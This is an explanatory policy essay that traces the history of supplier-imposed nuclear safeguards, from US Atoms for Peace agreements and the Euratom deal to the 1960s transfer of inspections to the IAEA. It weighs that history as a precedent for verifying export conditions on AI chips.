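# Supplier-imposed nuclear safeguards as a precedent for chip-based AI verification

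## What are supplier-imposed safeguards, and why compare them with rules for AI chips?

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, reporting and inspection meant to show that a state does not use nuclear material or equipment for weapons or other forbidden purposes. They are supplier-imposed when the seller will not deliver unless the buyer accepts them. The United States began selling reactors and fuel on these terms in 1955. During the 1960s it passed most of the inspection work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body. From 1992 the main exporting states refused new sales to most buyers that kept part of their nuclear programme closed to inspectors.

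The United States is now considering similar conditions for exports of AI chips, the processors companies use to train artificial intelligence. Some writers hope that such conditions could develop into a way of verifying international agreements about AI. Whether the nuclear record supports that hope depends on what the nuclear conditions did, which requires a little physics to explain.

### How a civilian reactor can serve a weapons programme

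Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which are isotopes, or atoms of the same element with different weights. Uranium-235 sustains the chain reaction in an ordinary reactor, and enrichment raises its share. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while bomb designers prefer about 90 per cent. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets the boundary between low and high enriched uranium at 20 per cent. It classes high enriched uranium as "direct use" material, which a state could make into a bomb without enriching it further. Sellers face a problem because the same technology can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material. A country that enriches natural uranium to reactor grade has already done more than half of the work of enriching it to bomb grade.

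Plutonium offers another route to a weapon. It hardly occurs in nature, but every reactor that burns uranium makes some. When a uranium-238 atom captures a neutron, it decays in two steps into plutonium-239. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until someone separates it chemically, which is called reprocessing. Several countries have reprocessed fuel to recycle the plutonium in reactors, but the same plutonium could be used in a weapon. An operator could also secretly put extra uranium in a reactor, leave it there to breed plutonium, and remove it.

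Heavy water is water whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium. It slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. A country with heavy water and a suitable reactor can therefore make plutonium without enriching uranium, which is why safeguards agreements can cover heavy water even though it contains no uranium or plutonium.

### What inspectors do

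A 2024 IAEA brochure compares the core of safeguards work to a bank audit. A plant's operator keeps records of all its nuclear material, and the state sends the IAEA reports based on those records. Inspectors then compare the records with the reports, and both with the material itself. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send small samples to a laboratory. They also check that the plant matches the design the state has described, because a hidden pipe or an extra room could allow material to be diverted without the records showing it.

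To account for nuclear material, inspectors take the opening stock of a defined area of the plant, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock that the operator can show them. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It should be zero when the material comes as whole fuel assemblies, but it almost never is when a plant handles powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors then have to judge whether error alone could explain the difference. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) write in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* that this is especially difficult at large reprocessing plants, where so much plutonium passes through that accounting could miss the loss of a bomb's worth over a year.

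Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspections. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last inspection, so inspectors do not need to measure its contents again. A camera over a spent-fuel pond records any movement of fuel. The IAEA also plans for cheating, and its glossary lists methods such as using dummy fuel assemblies, falsifying records, and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Inspectors also wipe surfaces to collect dust, which can carry traces of high enriched uranium or separated plutonium that the state never declared.

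IAEA safeguards are a fairly small operation for their reach. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports IAEA figures for 2025 of nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. The regular safeguards budget in 2023 was €162 million.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot stop the state that hosts them from diverting nuclear material, which means moving it from a permitted use to a forbidden one. Stieff Research and Development's *The International Atomic Energy Agency and International Safeguards*, a 1977 appendix to a report for the US Congress, made this point and added that the agency has no police powers and had no mandate to look for secret plants. The last limit has eased since the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons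 programme in 1991, after which the IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. It was in force in 142 states by mid-2024. The agency still has no police powers. Safeguards work by making early discovery likely enough to deter diversion, and governments decide what follows a discovery, usually in the United Nations Security Council. Inspectors do not have to prove that missing material went into a bomb, because the standard treaty agreement counts removal for "purposes unknown" as diversion. Carlson and colleagues note that this spares inspectors a burden of proof they could hardly meet.

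### How much material matters

Inspectors need a threshold because no audit can account for every gram. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it might be possible to make a nuclear explosive. Inspectors also have a deadline for detecting missing material, which should be shorter the faster a state could turn that material into metal parts for a bomb. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's glossary, and the deadlines from Carlson and colleagues.

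| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb parts | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| High enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
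| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, including the conversion facilities and the bomb's non-nuclear parts. The figures for high and low enriched uranium count only the uranium-235, so one significant quantity of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent contains nearly two tonnes of uranium. The 10-tonne figure for natural uranium counts all the uranium. A significant quantity of plutonium is far smaller relative to what the industry produces. A large power reactor of the common type makes roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, or about 25 significant quantities, though all of it stays in the spent fuel until someone reprocesses it. In 2023 the IAEA had about 236,000 significant quantities under safeguards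 across all materials.

Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the significant quantity is a planning number that allows for losses in manufacture. People often mistake it for the least amount that would make a bomb, but a capable state might manage with less. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms for plutonium, while the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and member states would have to pay for it. The threshold is therefore partly a budget decision, and a state could in principle divert enough for a weapon while staying under it. Any scheme for counting chips would also have to choose a threshold, and someone would have to pay for the inspections it required.

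### Why a state lets inspectors in

A sovereign state does not have to admit foreign inspectors. States that have admitted them did so because a seller required it, a treaty obliged them to, or they offered voluntarily.

The first nuclear safeguards were conditions that sellers placed on their exports. Governments failed to agree on international control of atomic energy when the United Nations took it up in 1946, so exporters set their own terms. They required buyers to declare that the goods were for peaceful use, and some sent their own inspectors to check. The United States wrote its demands into a bilateral agreement with each buyer. Safeguards of this type are item-specific, meaning that they cover the reactor or fuel that the seller delivered and whatever the buyer produces with it. The buyer may run a plant of its own design next door, with its own uranium, without having to accept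 inspections there.

The IAEA, which took over much of this work, goes back to a speech that President Eisenhower gave at the United Nations in December 1953. It opened in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and to check that states did not use it for military purposes. Its founding statute let it apply safeguards to its own projects, to deals between states if the parties asked, and to any activity that a state chose to submit. It could not require inspections of a country that had not agreed to them.

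The treaty obligation to accept safeguards came with the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. The NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whatever its origin. These "full-scope" safeguards cover reactors the country built itself as well as imported ones, and they still apply if the country stops buying from abroad. The main suppliers later made full-scope safeguards their own condition of sale.

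The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, but each has voluntarily offered to accept some. The state lists civilian facilities it is willing to open, the IAEA selects some of them to inspect, and the state can later remove a facility from the list. One purpose of the offers was to address a commercial concern that inspections would burden the nuclear industries of other countries but not those of the five. The offers do little to check any state's behaviour, and Carlson and colleagues report that the IAEA has usually cut these inspections first when money ran short.

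The treaty is now a far more common basis for safeguards than the other two grounds, according to IAEA figures for 2024. Of the 190 states with safeguards in force, 182 had full-scope agreements and five had voluntary offers. Only India, Israel and Pakistan, none of them a party to the NPT, had item-specific agreements. The type of agreement limits what the agency can conclude. It found that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the full-scope states, where inspectors had the wider access of the Additional Protocol and had finished their evaluation. For India, Israel and Pakistan, it could vouch only for the items under inspection.

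### The comparison with AI chips

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training a leading AI model can take tens of thousands of these chips or more, running together for weeks or months, so a state that wants to train one needs chips in bulk. Under a verified AI agreement, a state would have to give other states good evidence that its large stocks of chips are where it declared them to be and that nobody is using them for training the agreement forbids.

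*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) reports proposals for an agency that would monitor advanced chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who have looked to the IAEA as a model. One plan it describes would confine research on the most powerful systems to a single international laboratory and prohibit it everywhere else. Such a ban would have little effect unless its members could detect unauthorised projects. Wasil also has doubts about the model, partly because the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the nuclear danger plain before the IAEA was founded, whereas experts still dispute whether and when AI will pose a comparable danger. The IAEA also reports violations but cannot punish them, so enforcement depends on the great powers, whose policies can change, as when the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with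 Iran in 2018.

The period when nuclear suppliers imposed their own safeguards is more like the present than the later period of treaties and inspectors, where most talk of an "IAEA for AI" starts. In 1955, before the IAEA or the NPT existed, a few states controlled reactors and enriched fuel that many others wanted, and they could make checks a condition of sale without waiting for a global agreement. Today a few companies, in a handful of countries, design and make the leading AI chips and the machines that produce them. A government with control over that supply could require location verification, meaning some method of checking that a chip is where its export authorisation requires it to be. The nuclear precedent suggests that checks that began as one seller's terms could then pass to an international body and later serve an agreement between states.

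Two tests apply to that precedent. The first is whether the reactors, fuel and heavy water that suppliers sold under inspection stayed out of weapons programmes, and whether inspectors noticed when they did not. The second is whether the conditions became an international system that buyers and rival suppliers accepted as legitimate, or whether those countries continued to see them as terms imposed by powerful states. A scheme could pass only one of these tests. Inspections might keep every exported reactor out of weapons work but cause so much resentment that no treaty could build on them, or they might spread to nearly every country but detect very little. The first test may be enough for a government that only wants to keep its chips out of the wrong hands. Anyone who hopes to verify an agreement that includes China needs the second as well, because China would have to trust the readings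 of a mechanism that began as an American export rule.

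## What did the United States demand of countries that bought its reactors and fuel?

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada decided not to share what they knew about the industrial uses of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed. *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace* (Willrich, 1966) recounts that Congress wrote this decision into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 opened the way to exports, but section 123 allowed major nuclear exports only to buyers that had signed an agreement for cooperation with the United States. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, drawn from both houses of Congress, had 30 days to review each agreement or amendment before it took effect, which gave the committee a say in the terms. In a speech printed in the committee's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), Senator Albert Gore recalled that the committee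 had refused to support the Tarapur power station in India until India accepted IAEA inspection.

The export programme was known as Atoms for Peace, after Eisenhower's December 1953 speech proposing that the nuclear powers give some of their material to an international stock for civilian use. The Soviet Union hesitated, and in the autumn of 1954 the United States turned to separate agreements with each buyer. US officials intended the safeguards in these agreements as a model for the future international agency, according to Ozga's *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (2001). Willrich reports that 39 agreements for cooperation were in effect by the end of 1964, and that the United States had by then sent about $117.5 million worth of nuclear material abroad.

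The Eisenhower administration at first gave surprisingly little thought to plutonium from power reactors. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) attributes this to the administration's fear of a Soviet stockpile large enough to destroy America's hundred largest cities in one attack, which outweighed its concern about bombs spreading to other countries. Eisenhower's advisers had worked out how to dilute the donated uranium so that nobody could easily steal enough for a weapon, but they had no plan for the plutonium that the new power reactors would make. Soviet officials pointed this out in talks in Moscow in March 1954. Eisenhower doubted that nuclear power would pay for at least another decade, so the problem seemed distant.

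### Research reactors and power reactors

The first agreements, signed in 1955, covered research reactors, which are small machines used for training and experiments and generate no electricity for sale. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran both the weapons programme and civilian nuclear work, supplied small quantities of fuel enriched to no more than 20 per cent. Israel's agreement, for example, provided for up to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, mainly for a 5-megawatt reactor at Nahal Soreq. That is less than half a significant quantity of high enriched uranium.

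The early agreements allowed only goods of little military value, so the United States asked for little inspection. It had the right to observe the reactor and its fuel from time to time. In papers prepared for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1965, the AEC's staff wrote that the limit on goods gave the agreements, to some degree, a "self-implementing safeguards system", and they considered occasional observation entirely adequate.

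Power reactors needed stricter terms because they would produce large amounts of plutonium. From 1956 the AEC wrote much broader inspection rights into what it called comprehensive agreements. Its customers would not have large reactors running for several years, but the AEC thought it should secure the rights first and could work out the inspection methods later. Power agreements also gave buyers access to information the government had not yet declassified, so American officials checked how a buyer would guard its facilities and required a secret annex on security. The United States did not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology under either type of agreement.

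### A power agreement, clause by clause

The United States signed an agreement containing most of these terms on 8 November 1958 with the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), the joint nuclear body of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Euratom was unusual among customers because it won the right to carry out the inspections itself. But the parties stated in an annex to the *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958) that they had based its safeguards principles partly on those in the ordinary American comprehensive agreements. In most clauses, the main difference is that an ordinary agreement gave the powers of control to the United States.

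The deal provided for power stations with a total capacity of about a million kilowatts, and most of the stations were to be running by the end of 1963. The United States offered to lend up to $135 million of the estimated $350 million construction cost, and to sell fuel containing up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235. That is 400 significant quantities by the IAEA's present measure for low enriched uranium.

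**Peaceful use.** Euratom guaranteed that nobody would use the American goods for atomic weapons, for research on them or "for any other military purpose". The last phrase is wide enough to rule out a reactor for a naval submarine. The guarantee also covered any nuclear material that the buyer used in American equipment, or produced with American equipment or fuel. If a buyer put its own uranium into an American reactor, the resulting plutonium fell under the agreement. The US Atomic Energy Commission called this principle "pursuit", and in its comprehensive agreements applied it to each successive generation of material. If plutonium bred from American fuel went into a second reactor, any plutonium bred there would also be under safeguards.

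Euratom needed the United States' consent to transfer the goods to unauthorised persons or out of its control. The transfer also had to fall within the recipient country's own agreement for cooperation with the United States. This stopped a buyer from moving equipment to a country that had made no promises about it.

For safeguards to work properly, someone had to review and approve the design of each reactor or plant that the United States had supplied, that handled American material, or that used plutonium produced from either. The reviewer had to be satisfied that the plant would serve no military purpose and that inspectors could do their job there. Under an ordinary agreement, the United States held the right of approval, so it could object to a locally built plant if the buyer wanted to use American fuel in it.

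Operators had to keep records accounting for all the nuclear material under the agreement, produce them on demand, and submit progress reports. Under an ordinary agreement, the buyer reported periodically on its stocks to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which compared the reports with its own shipping records.

Inspectors were to have access "at all times" to all places and data, and to anyone whose job involved the safeguarded goods, as needed to account for the material and check that the buyer was keeping its promises. They could also take their own measurements. The comprehensive agreements gave American inspectors a similar right to enter another country's facilities, limited to specific items. The AEC's staff described this right as unprecedented in international relations.

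**Reprocessing.** The United States offered to reprocess Euratom's spent fuel at its domestic prices for as long as it provided the service to American companies. Operators were not allowed to alter the fuel elements between taking them out of the reactor and delivering them for reprocessing, which made it harder to remove plutonium on the way. But the recovered material went back to Europe unless the parties agreed otherwise. Under an ordinary agreement, the United States could approve or refuse the buyer's reprocessing arrangements, depending on whether inspectors could safeguard them effectively.

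A buyer could keep the plutonium its reactors made if it used it peacefully and under safeguards. If Euratom had more than it needed, the IAEA had the first option to buy the surplus, at the American price for plutonium as fuel. If the IAEA declined, the United States was prepared to buy it at the same price. For reactors in the joint programme, the American commitment to buy covered at most ten years of operation. Material not in use had to be stored under safeguards.

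The agreement with Euratom was to run for 25 years, but cooperation would continue only while Euratom maintained an effective safeguards system. The text sets out no scale of penalties for a breach. Ordinary agreements were not much stronger on enforcement. Ozga writes that American officials thought enforcement hardly mattered because the buyers were friendly countries, and that ending an agreement required the buyer only to return the material. This remedy depended on the cooperation of a government that had just broken the agreement. The end of an agreement could also raise questions without a breach. When Israel's agreement came up for renewal in April 1965, the administration sent the amendment to Congress too late for the full 30-day wait, and had to obtain an assurance from Israel that the old terms would still apply to what Israel had received.

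### What American inspectors did

The AEC's staff described a typical inspection in papers they gave the Joint Committee. The inspectors planned their visits twice a year. Before a trip, they checked the buyer's reports against American shipping records. They also looked for unusually large processing losses, since a state could hide a theft by reporting it as waste. About three weeks before the visit, the American embassy usually told the host government which sites the inspectors wanted to see. Inspectors thus normally used much less than their right of access "at all times", but the staff argued that the right itself had some value so long as inspectors remained able to use it.

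At a reactor, the inspectors first checked the local records against the national ones. They then counted the unused fuel elements and, where they could, matched the serial numbers. They scanned some of these elements with a portable gamma-ray detector, because uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy. Spent fuel was too radioactive to handle, so they counted the elements in the storage pond and looked for Cerenkov radiation, a glow in the water around fuel that has been in a working reactor. Sometimes they had an element raised towards the surface to see whether the radiation there increased as it should.

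The fuel inside a running reactor was harder to check. In a pool-type research reactor, inspectors could look down through the water and count the fuel elements. In other reactors, they had to rely on indirect signs such as the power meter, the cooling water's temperature and flow, and the control rod settings. A full check came only later, when a plant in the United States or a safeguarded plant elsewhere reprocessed the spent fuel and measured its contents. At fuel factories and laboratories, where the material might be a powder or a solution, inspectors weighed containers and took samples back to AEC laboratories.

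The staff acknowledged that records alone were not enough, because a government that diverts uranium can order everyone at the plant to help and keep a complete set of false books, whereas an employee who steals uranium has to deceive the company. Even so, the typical inspection they described did not use seals or other physical security measures.

The AEC used criteria adopted by the IAEA to decide how often to inspect. For reactors that produced up to 100 megawatts of heat, the IAEA's formula allowed more inspections as the reactor's capacity to produce material rose, up to six a year. The formula was based on the assumption that inspectors should be able to detect the loss of 200 grams of fissionable material, one-fortieth of a significant quantity of plutonium, between visits. Nobody had much experience to show whether this was possible at a large plant. Up to 1965, most of the facilities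 that American inspectors visited were research reactors and the factories that made their fuel.

Ozga reports that AEC inspectors made 52 inspections in five countries in 1969, an average of about ten per country, or nearly one a month. That total is a poor guide to the number of inspections at the programme's height, because by 1969 the United States had passed the inspections in many other countries to the IAEA.

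### What sellers gave up to win customers

Ozga finds that as sellers signed more agreements, they closed some gaps in the accounting rules but gave up limits on what a buyer could have. A buyer in 1960 therefore faced more thorough accounting than a buyer in 1955 but could hold more dangerous material. One gap concerned plutonium that formed outside the American fuel elements, for instance in uranium that the buyer placed elsewhere in the reactor. Early agreements gave the United States little or no control over this plutonium. American officials noticed the gap in 1956, and the Euratom agreement of 1958 covered all material produced with American equipment.

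Commercial pressure explains much of the change. In December 1955 an AEC task force on safeguards concluded that officials had given almost no thought to diversion from power reactors while they were trying to draw customers away from less restrictive British and Soviet offers. The competition continued. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, written after the IAEA's September 1960 conference, raised the possibility that a rival would offer India a large power reactor on easy credit and with "no strings attached", meaning no safeguards.

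The United States had considered leasing its fuel instead of selling it. Officials saw a psychological advantage in the uranium remaining American property while it was in the buyer's reactor. But leasing cost the United States more, because the owner of leased fuel has to finance it for years. The AEC decided that ownership was not critical as long as the material was under safeguards, and it came to prefer sales. In the Euratom agreement, the buyer holds title to the fuel.

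The 20 per cent limit on enrichment had two purposes. It made buyers less likely to divert the fuel, and it made secret production of plutonium harder, because a buyer could not run a reactor designed for low enriched fuel on its own natural uranium. The limit proved impractical for some designs, especially materials testing reactors, which expose samples to intense radiation. With highly enriched fuel, these reactors could have smaller cores and run more safely, and each fuel element might cost half as much.

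Britain set no such limit. British officials believed that inspection gave enough protection, and argued that a cap on enrichment made no sense without matching controls on plutonium. They had a point, because highly enriched fuel contains little uranium-238 and so breeds very little plutonium, while low enriched fuel breeds a good deal. The cap made it harder to build a bomb with uranium but did nothing to prevent building one with plutonium.

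American officials feared that the 20 per cent limit on enrichment would lead customers to turn to Britain and complain that the United States was using fuel at home that it refused to sell abroad. In 1958 the United States decided that the limit duplicated protections already in its agreements, and that keeping it might suggest a lack of faith in safeguards. American suppliers could now export uranium enriched to as much as 90 per cent for certain reactors, with up to 8 kilograms in each core and more for testing reactors, replacement and stock. The AEC relaxed the rule again in 1959. The Euratom agreement, signed in November 1958, kept the 20 per cent limit for power reactors but allowed 90 per cent for research and testing reactors within the 8-kilogram limit.

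The argument that the enrichment limit duplicated inspection is hard to accept. A thief who gets 20 per cent fuel past inspectors still has to enrich it to reach the grade that bomb designers prefer, whereas 90 per cent fuel is already at that grade. The limit was a backup for when inspection failed, which is roughly what the AEC's staff meant when they later called the early agreements self-implementing.

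The United States also dropped its option to buy back plutonium that buyers did not need. It did not want to store the whole world's civilian plutonium while no international authority existed to take charge of it. In later agreements it narrowed its control over reprocessing and reviewed only whether adequate safeguards would apply. Both changes left buyers with more plutonium, with inspection as the main protection against misuse.

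British and Canadian terms were often looser than American ones, although the three governments consulted each other closely. Britain sold natural-uranium power reactors to Italy and Japan without requiring safeguards on the uranium itself. The five cooperation treaties Canada signed between 1957 and 1959 contained few firm promises of peaceful use, did little to stop buyers from passing on information, and often did not provide for safeguards to continue after the treaty ended. Canada had already eased its demands over CIRUS, a research reactor for India, after India hinted that it could go to the Soviet Union instead. Unusually, some Canadian agreements allowed both parties to apply safeguards.

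Sellers could see that they were undercutting one another. Officials from Australia, Britain, Canada, South Africa and the United States met in 1957 and 1958 to try to agree on common standards, and several other exporters later joined the talks. Canada refused to demand safeguards on uranium unless every seller did, and Britain took the same position on equipment. France and South Africa rejected safeguards on heavy water, partly because Norway was selling it without any. South Africa began reporting its exports to the group but stopped when the others failed to do the same. No seller wanted to lose business by imposing a condition first, even one that all of them might have accepted together.

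In 1957 Japan resisted American safeguards on successive generations of plutonium, pointing out that the IAEA's statute did not explicitly require them. The 1963 American agreement with India applied safeguards to the fuel but not to the equipment. Sterling Cole, a former American congressman who was the IAEA's first director general, accused the United States of letting its customers write their own rules.

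### What the Soviet Union did instead

The Soviet Union sold reactors to its allies and a few other states without formal inspection. Buyers promised to use the goods for the agreed purposes and not to pass equipment, fuel or technical secrets to anyone else. Willrich notes that the Soviet government presented the absence of explicit safeguards as a sign of respect for the buyer's sovereignty and confidence in their relations.

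The Soviet Union kept control by other means. Buyers had to return their spent fuel, which deprived them of the plutonium and let Soviet specialists analyse the fuel for signs that the reactor had been misused. Buyers also depended on the Soviet Union for new fuel, which was low enriched. Nearly all the projects were small, at 2,000 kilowatts or less. Most buyers also accepted Soviet technicians, some of whom were trained to detect diversion.

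The Soviet system was in one respect stricter than the American one, which let buyers keep their plutonium and relied on inspectors to watch it. It also spared buyers the embarrassment of formal inspections. But it worked only while the buyer had a small programme and could not get fuel elsewhere, and customers complained of high prices, long delays and unreliable equipment. It also gave other governments no evidence that the customers were complying, so they had to take the Soviet Union's word for it. An inspection system could, at least in principle, pass its findings to a third party.

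### Why Euratom could inspect itself

The United States had planned to offer every buyer of power reactors essentially the same terms, to avoid implying that some countries were more trustworthy than others. It also wanted those terms to match the IAEA's future ones, so that no country could get an easier deal by dealing directly with the United States. It gave up this plan when Euratom's members insisted on running their own control system, because it wanted a European market for its reactors and a stronger Western Europe against the Soviet Union. Ozga finds that American officials knew the concession would seriously damage the IAEA's position as the central control body. They hoped the European system would eventually reinforce the international one.

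The United States kept some oversight. It helped set up the European system, and the agreement provided for frequent consultations and exchanges of visits to satisfy both sides that the system worked. Euratom also agreed to consult the IAEA so that their safeguards would be reasonably compatible. The term "self-inspection" is slightly misleading, because the inspectors worked for a commission above the six governments. Still, Euratom's members had a shared interest in smooth nuclear trade, and American officials could visit and consult but did not have the inspectors' right of access to every place and record.

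Buyers outside Europe reacted badly to the favours done for Western Europe, and some regarded the countries that promoted safeguards as hypocrites. South Africa cited those favours when it opposed stricter safeguards. The United States, Britain and Canada had weakened their case even earlier, because their first agreements with one another included no inspection rights and no duty to report quantities of material. Britain also wanted easier terms for members of the Commonwealth. A buyer in Asia or Latin America could see that the strictness of its inspections depended partly on how close its political ties were to the seller.

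## How were American inspections handed to the IAEA in the 1960s?

The United States prepared for the handover before the IAEA existed. From 1956, its agreements for cooperation included a promise to consult the buyer about transferring inspections to an international agency. The IAEA's statute, which governments approved that October, allowed the agency to apply safeguards to a deal between two states if both asked. In April 1965, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that American inspection had been an interim measure that let exports begin without undue delay.

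The interim lasted until 1963 because the IAEA at first had no rules for inspections, and its members disagreed about whether it should inspect at all. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, recounts that in June 1958 the Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body, voted down a motion to postpone setting up a safeguards division, which the Soviet Union had supported. Fischer, who worked for the IAEA from its first year until 1981, traces the Soviet attitude partly to the American deal with Euratom. Since Euratom would inspect itself, the Soviet Union could not expect IAEA inspections of West Germany's nuclear industry, the one it distrusted most, and had no reason to help the IAEA build a system.

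The IAEA's first safeguards case was a Japanese research reactor called JRR-3, for which Canada had in effect donated natural uranium fuel. Japan and Canada brought the reactor to the agency to get IAEA safeguards started. In January 1959, after several days of argument, the Board approved terms for this one reactor by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. Several governors then asked for general rules, because even minor deals would take far too long at that pace.

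### Rules for small reactors

The IAEA publishes its safeguards rules as numbered information circulars, or INFCIRCs. The first rulebook, INFCIRC/26, took nearly two years to agree. An expert committee under Gunnar Randers, the director of Norway's atomic energy institute, drafted it. The General Conference, where all member states sit, debated the text heatedly in 1960 but voted only to take note of it. The Board approved it on 31 January 1961, over Indian and Soviet opposition.

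INFCIRC/26 covered reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, which in practice meant research and experimental reactors. Commercial power reactors were well above this limit. The American Yankee reactor, for example, produced 600 megawatts of heat and could make more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, or over 12 significant quantities. The IAEA's rules therefore covered only the reactors that worried suppliers least, and not those that had led the United States to demand broad inspection rights.

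The rulebook was also very hard to read, and Fischer quotes a description of it as "one of the most convoluted pieces of verbal expression in history". One complication was that it applied safeguards permanently to some items, such as a reactor that a state had placed under inspection, and only temporarily to others, such as a plant holding safeguarded fuel.

In June 1961 the Board added rules for inspectors. A state had to approve each inspector and could withdraw its approval at any time. Except in an emergency, the agency had to give at least a week's notice, with the inspectors' names, their time and place of arrival, and the items they wanted to see. The state could choose their route and send its own officials with them. Fischer attributes these limits to governments' shock at the idea of admitting foreign officials to their most advanced laboratories. Fear of industrial and military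 espionage made governments complain more strongly that the nuclear powers, Euratom's members and the Soviet Union's allies would all be exempt.

Despite its faults, INFCIRC/26 was the first common standard for safeguards. Western suppliers had quarrelled for years over how intrusive inspections should be. The United States could now ask buyers to accept published rules that the IAEA's members had debated and voted on. Without such rules, it could hardly have asked them to exchange American inspectors for international ones.

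### The Smyth report

In the autumn of 1961 the State Department appointed an advisory committee on American policy towards the IAEA. Its chairman was Henry Smyth, a scientist and former AEC commissioner who represented the United States at the agency. The committee reported on 19 May 1962 that it expected nuclear power to become economic soon in several parts of the world, which would make safeguards on large reactors urgent. It recommended that the United States transfer activities under its existing bilateral agreements to the IAEA "wherever practical".

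Smyth explained the last two words at a hearing that August, printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *United States Policy Toward the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1962). Many buyers preferred to deal with the United States alone, and the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, said it was sometimes difficult to steer them to the IAEA. The government did not always try hard to do so. Holifield had heard that American officials were discussing a bilateral power agreement with India, which seemed to him directly contrary to Smyth's advice.

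Representative Craig Hosmer warned that if spent fuel came back to the United States for reprocessing, international inspectors would have to follow it into plants that also handled material for American weapons. Smyth accepted that this was a difficulty and hoped that purely civilian reprocessing plants would eventually remove it. He said a prudent manager of a nuclear plant would want outsiders to check the records now and then anyway, so the remaining objection to international inspectors was psychological and political.

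From 1961 to 1963, the Kennedy administration's departments and agencies argued about how to overcome that objection. The United States could refuse to supply countries that rejected IAEA inspection, or it could try to persuade them. The administration generally chose persuasion, because many countries had misgivings about IAEA safeguards and it wanted their agreement.

The government had several reasons for transferring inspections to the IAEA. Seaborg told the Joint Committee that no country could prevent the spread of weapons alone, because a buyer could always turn to a supplier with looser requirements. Uniform international safeguards would reduce that temptation. He also expected a multilateral system to be more efficient and objective than bilateral ones, and to contribute to arms control in the long run. The argument about objectivity is the strongest. American inspectors could tell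 their own government that Japan had kept its promises, but a third country had little reason to rely on a report by Japan's supplier and ally.

### The Soviet change of policy

The handover became much easier in 1963. In February the Board agreed, without a dissenting vote, that the rules should cover reactors of any size. In June the Soviet Union joined the other members in provisionally approving the revised rules and calling for a review of the whole system. Its governor, Vassily Emelyanov, surprised the Board by saying that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. The Board gave the rules final approval in February 1964.

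Fischer reviews several explanations. The French official Bertrand Goldschmidt credited the thaw in American-Soviet relations after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Another possible cause was the Soviet Union's experience with China, which it had helped to work towards a bomb before the two countries fell out. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that his government had packed a prototype weapon for shipment to China before cancelling the delivery, though Fischer warns that Khrushchev is not always reliable.

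Fischer has no doubt that the underlying cause of Soviet support for a stronger IAEA was concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. He acknowledges the difficulty that in 1963 the Euratom arrangement still kept IAEA inspectors out of West Germany, and nobody could be sure that it would ever let them in. The Soviet Union would have had to back the agency in the hope of extending its inspections there later. That reading fits an offer by its allies Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1966 to place their entire nuclear programmes under IAEA safeguards if West Germany did the same.

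Whatever the Soviet Union's motive, buyers that disliked IAEA inspection could no longer expect Moscow to argue their case on the Board. Safeguards also looked less like a tool of one side in the Cold War.

### How a trilateral agreement worked

On 23 September 1963 the United States, Japan and the IAEA signed the first trilateral agreement, under which the agency took over inspecting American goods in Japan. These included two large reactors, one of them a demonstration power station, and 11 smaller reactors and test assemblies. Japan had proposed the transfer in September 1958, and the United States had agreed to make it once the agency was ready.

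The *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, left the older agreement for cooperation between Japan and the United States in place and added a second set of promises. Japan promised not to use the American goods, or anything made with them, to further any military purpose. The United States made the same promise about any plutonium that Japan produced under the agreement and sent to America. The IAEA agreed to check that both countries kept these promises.

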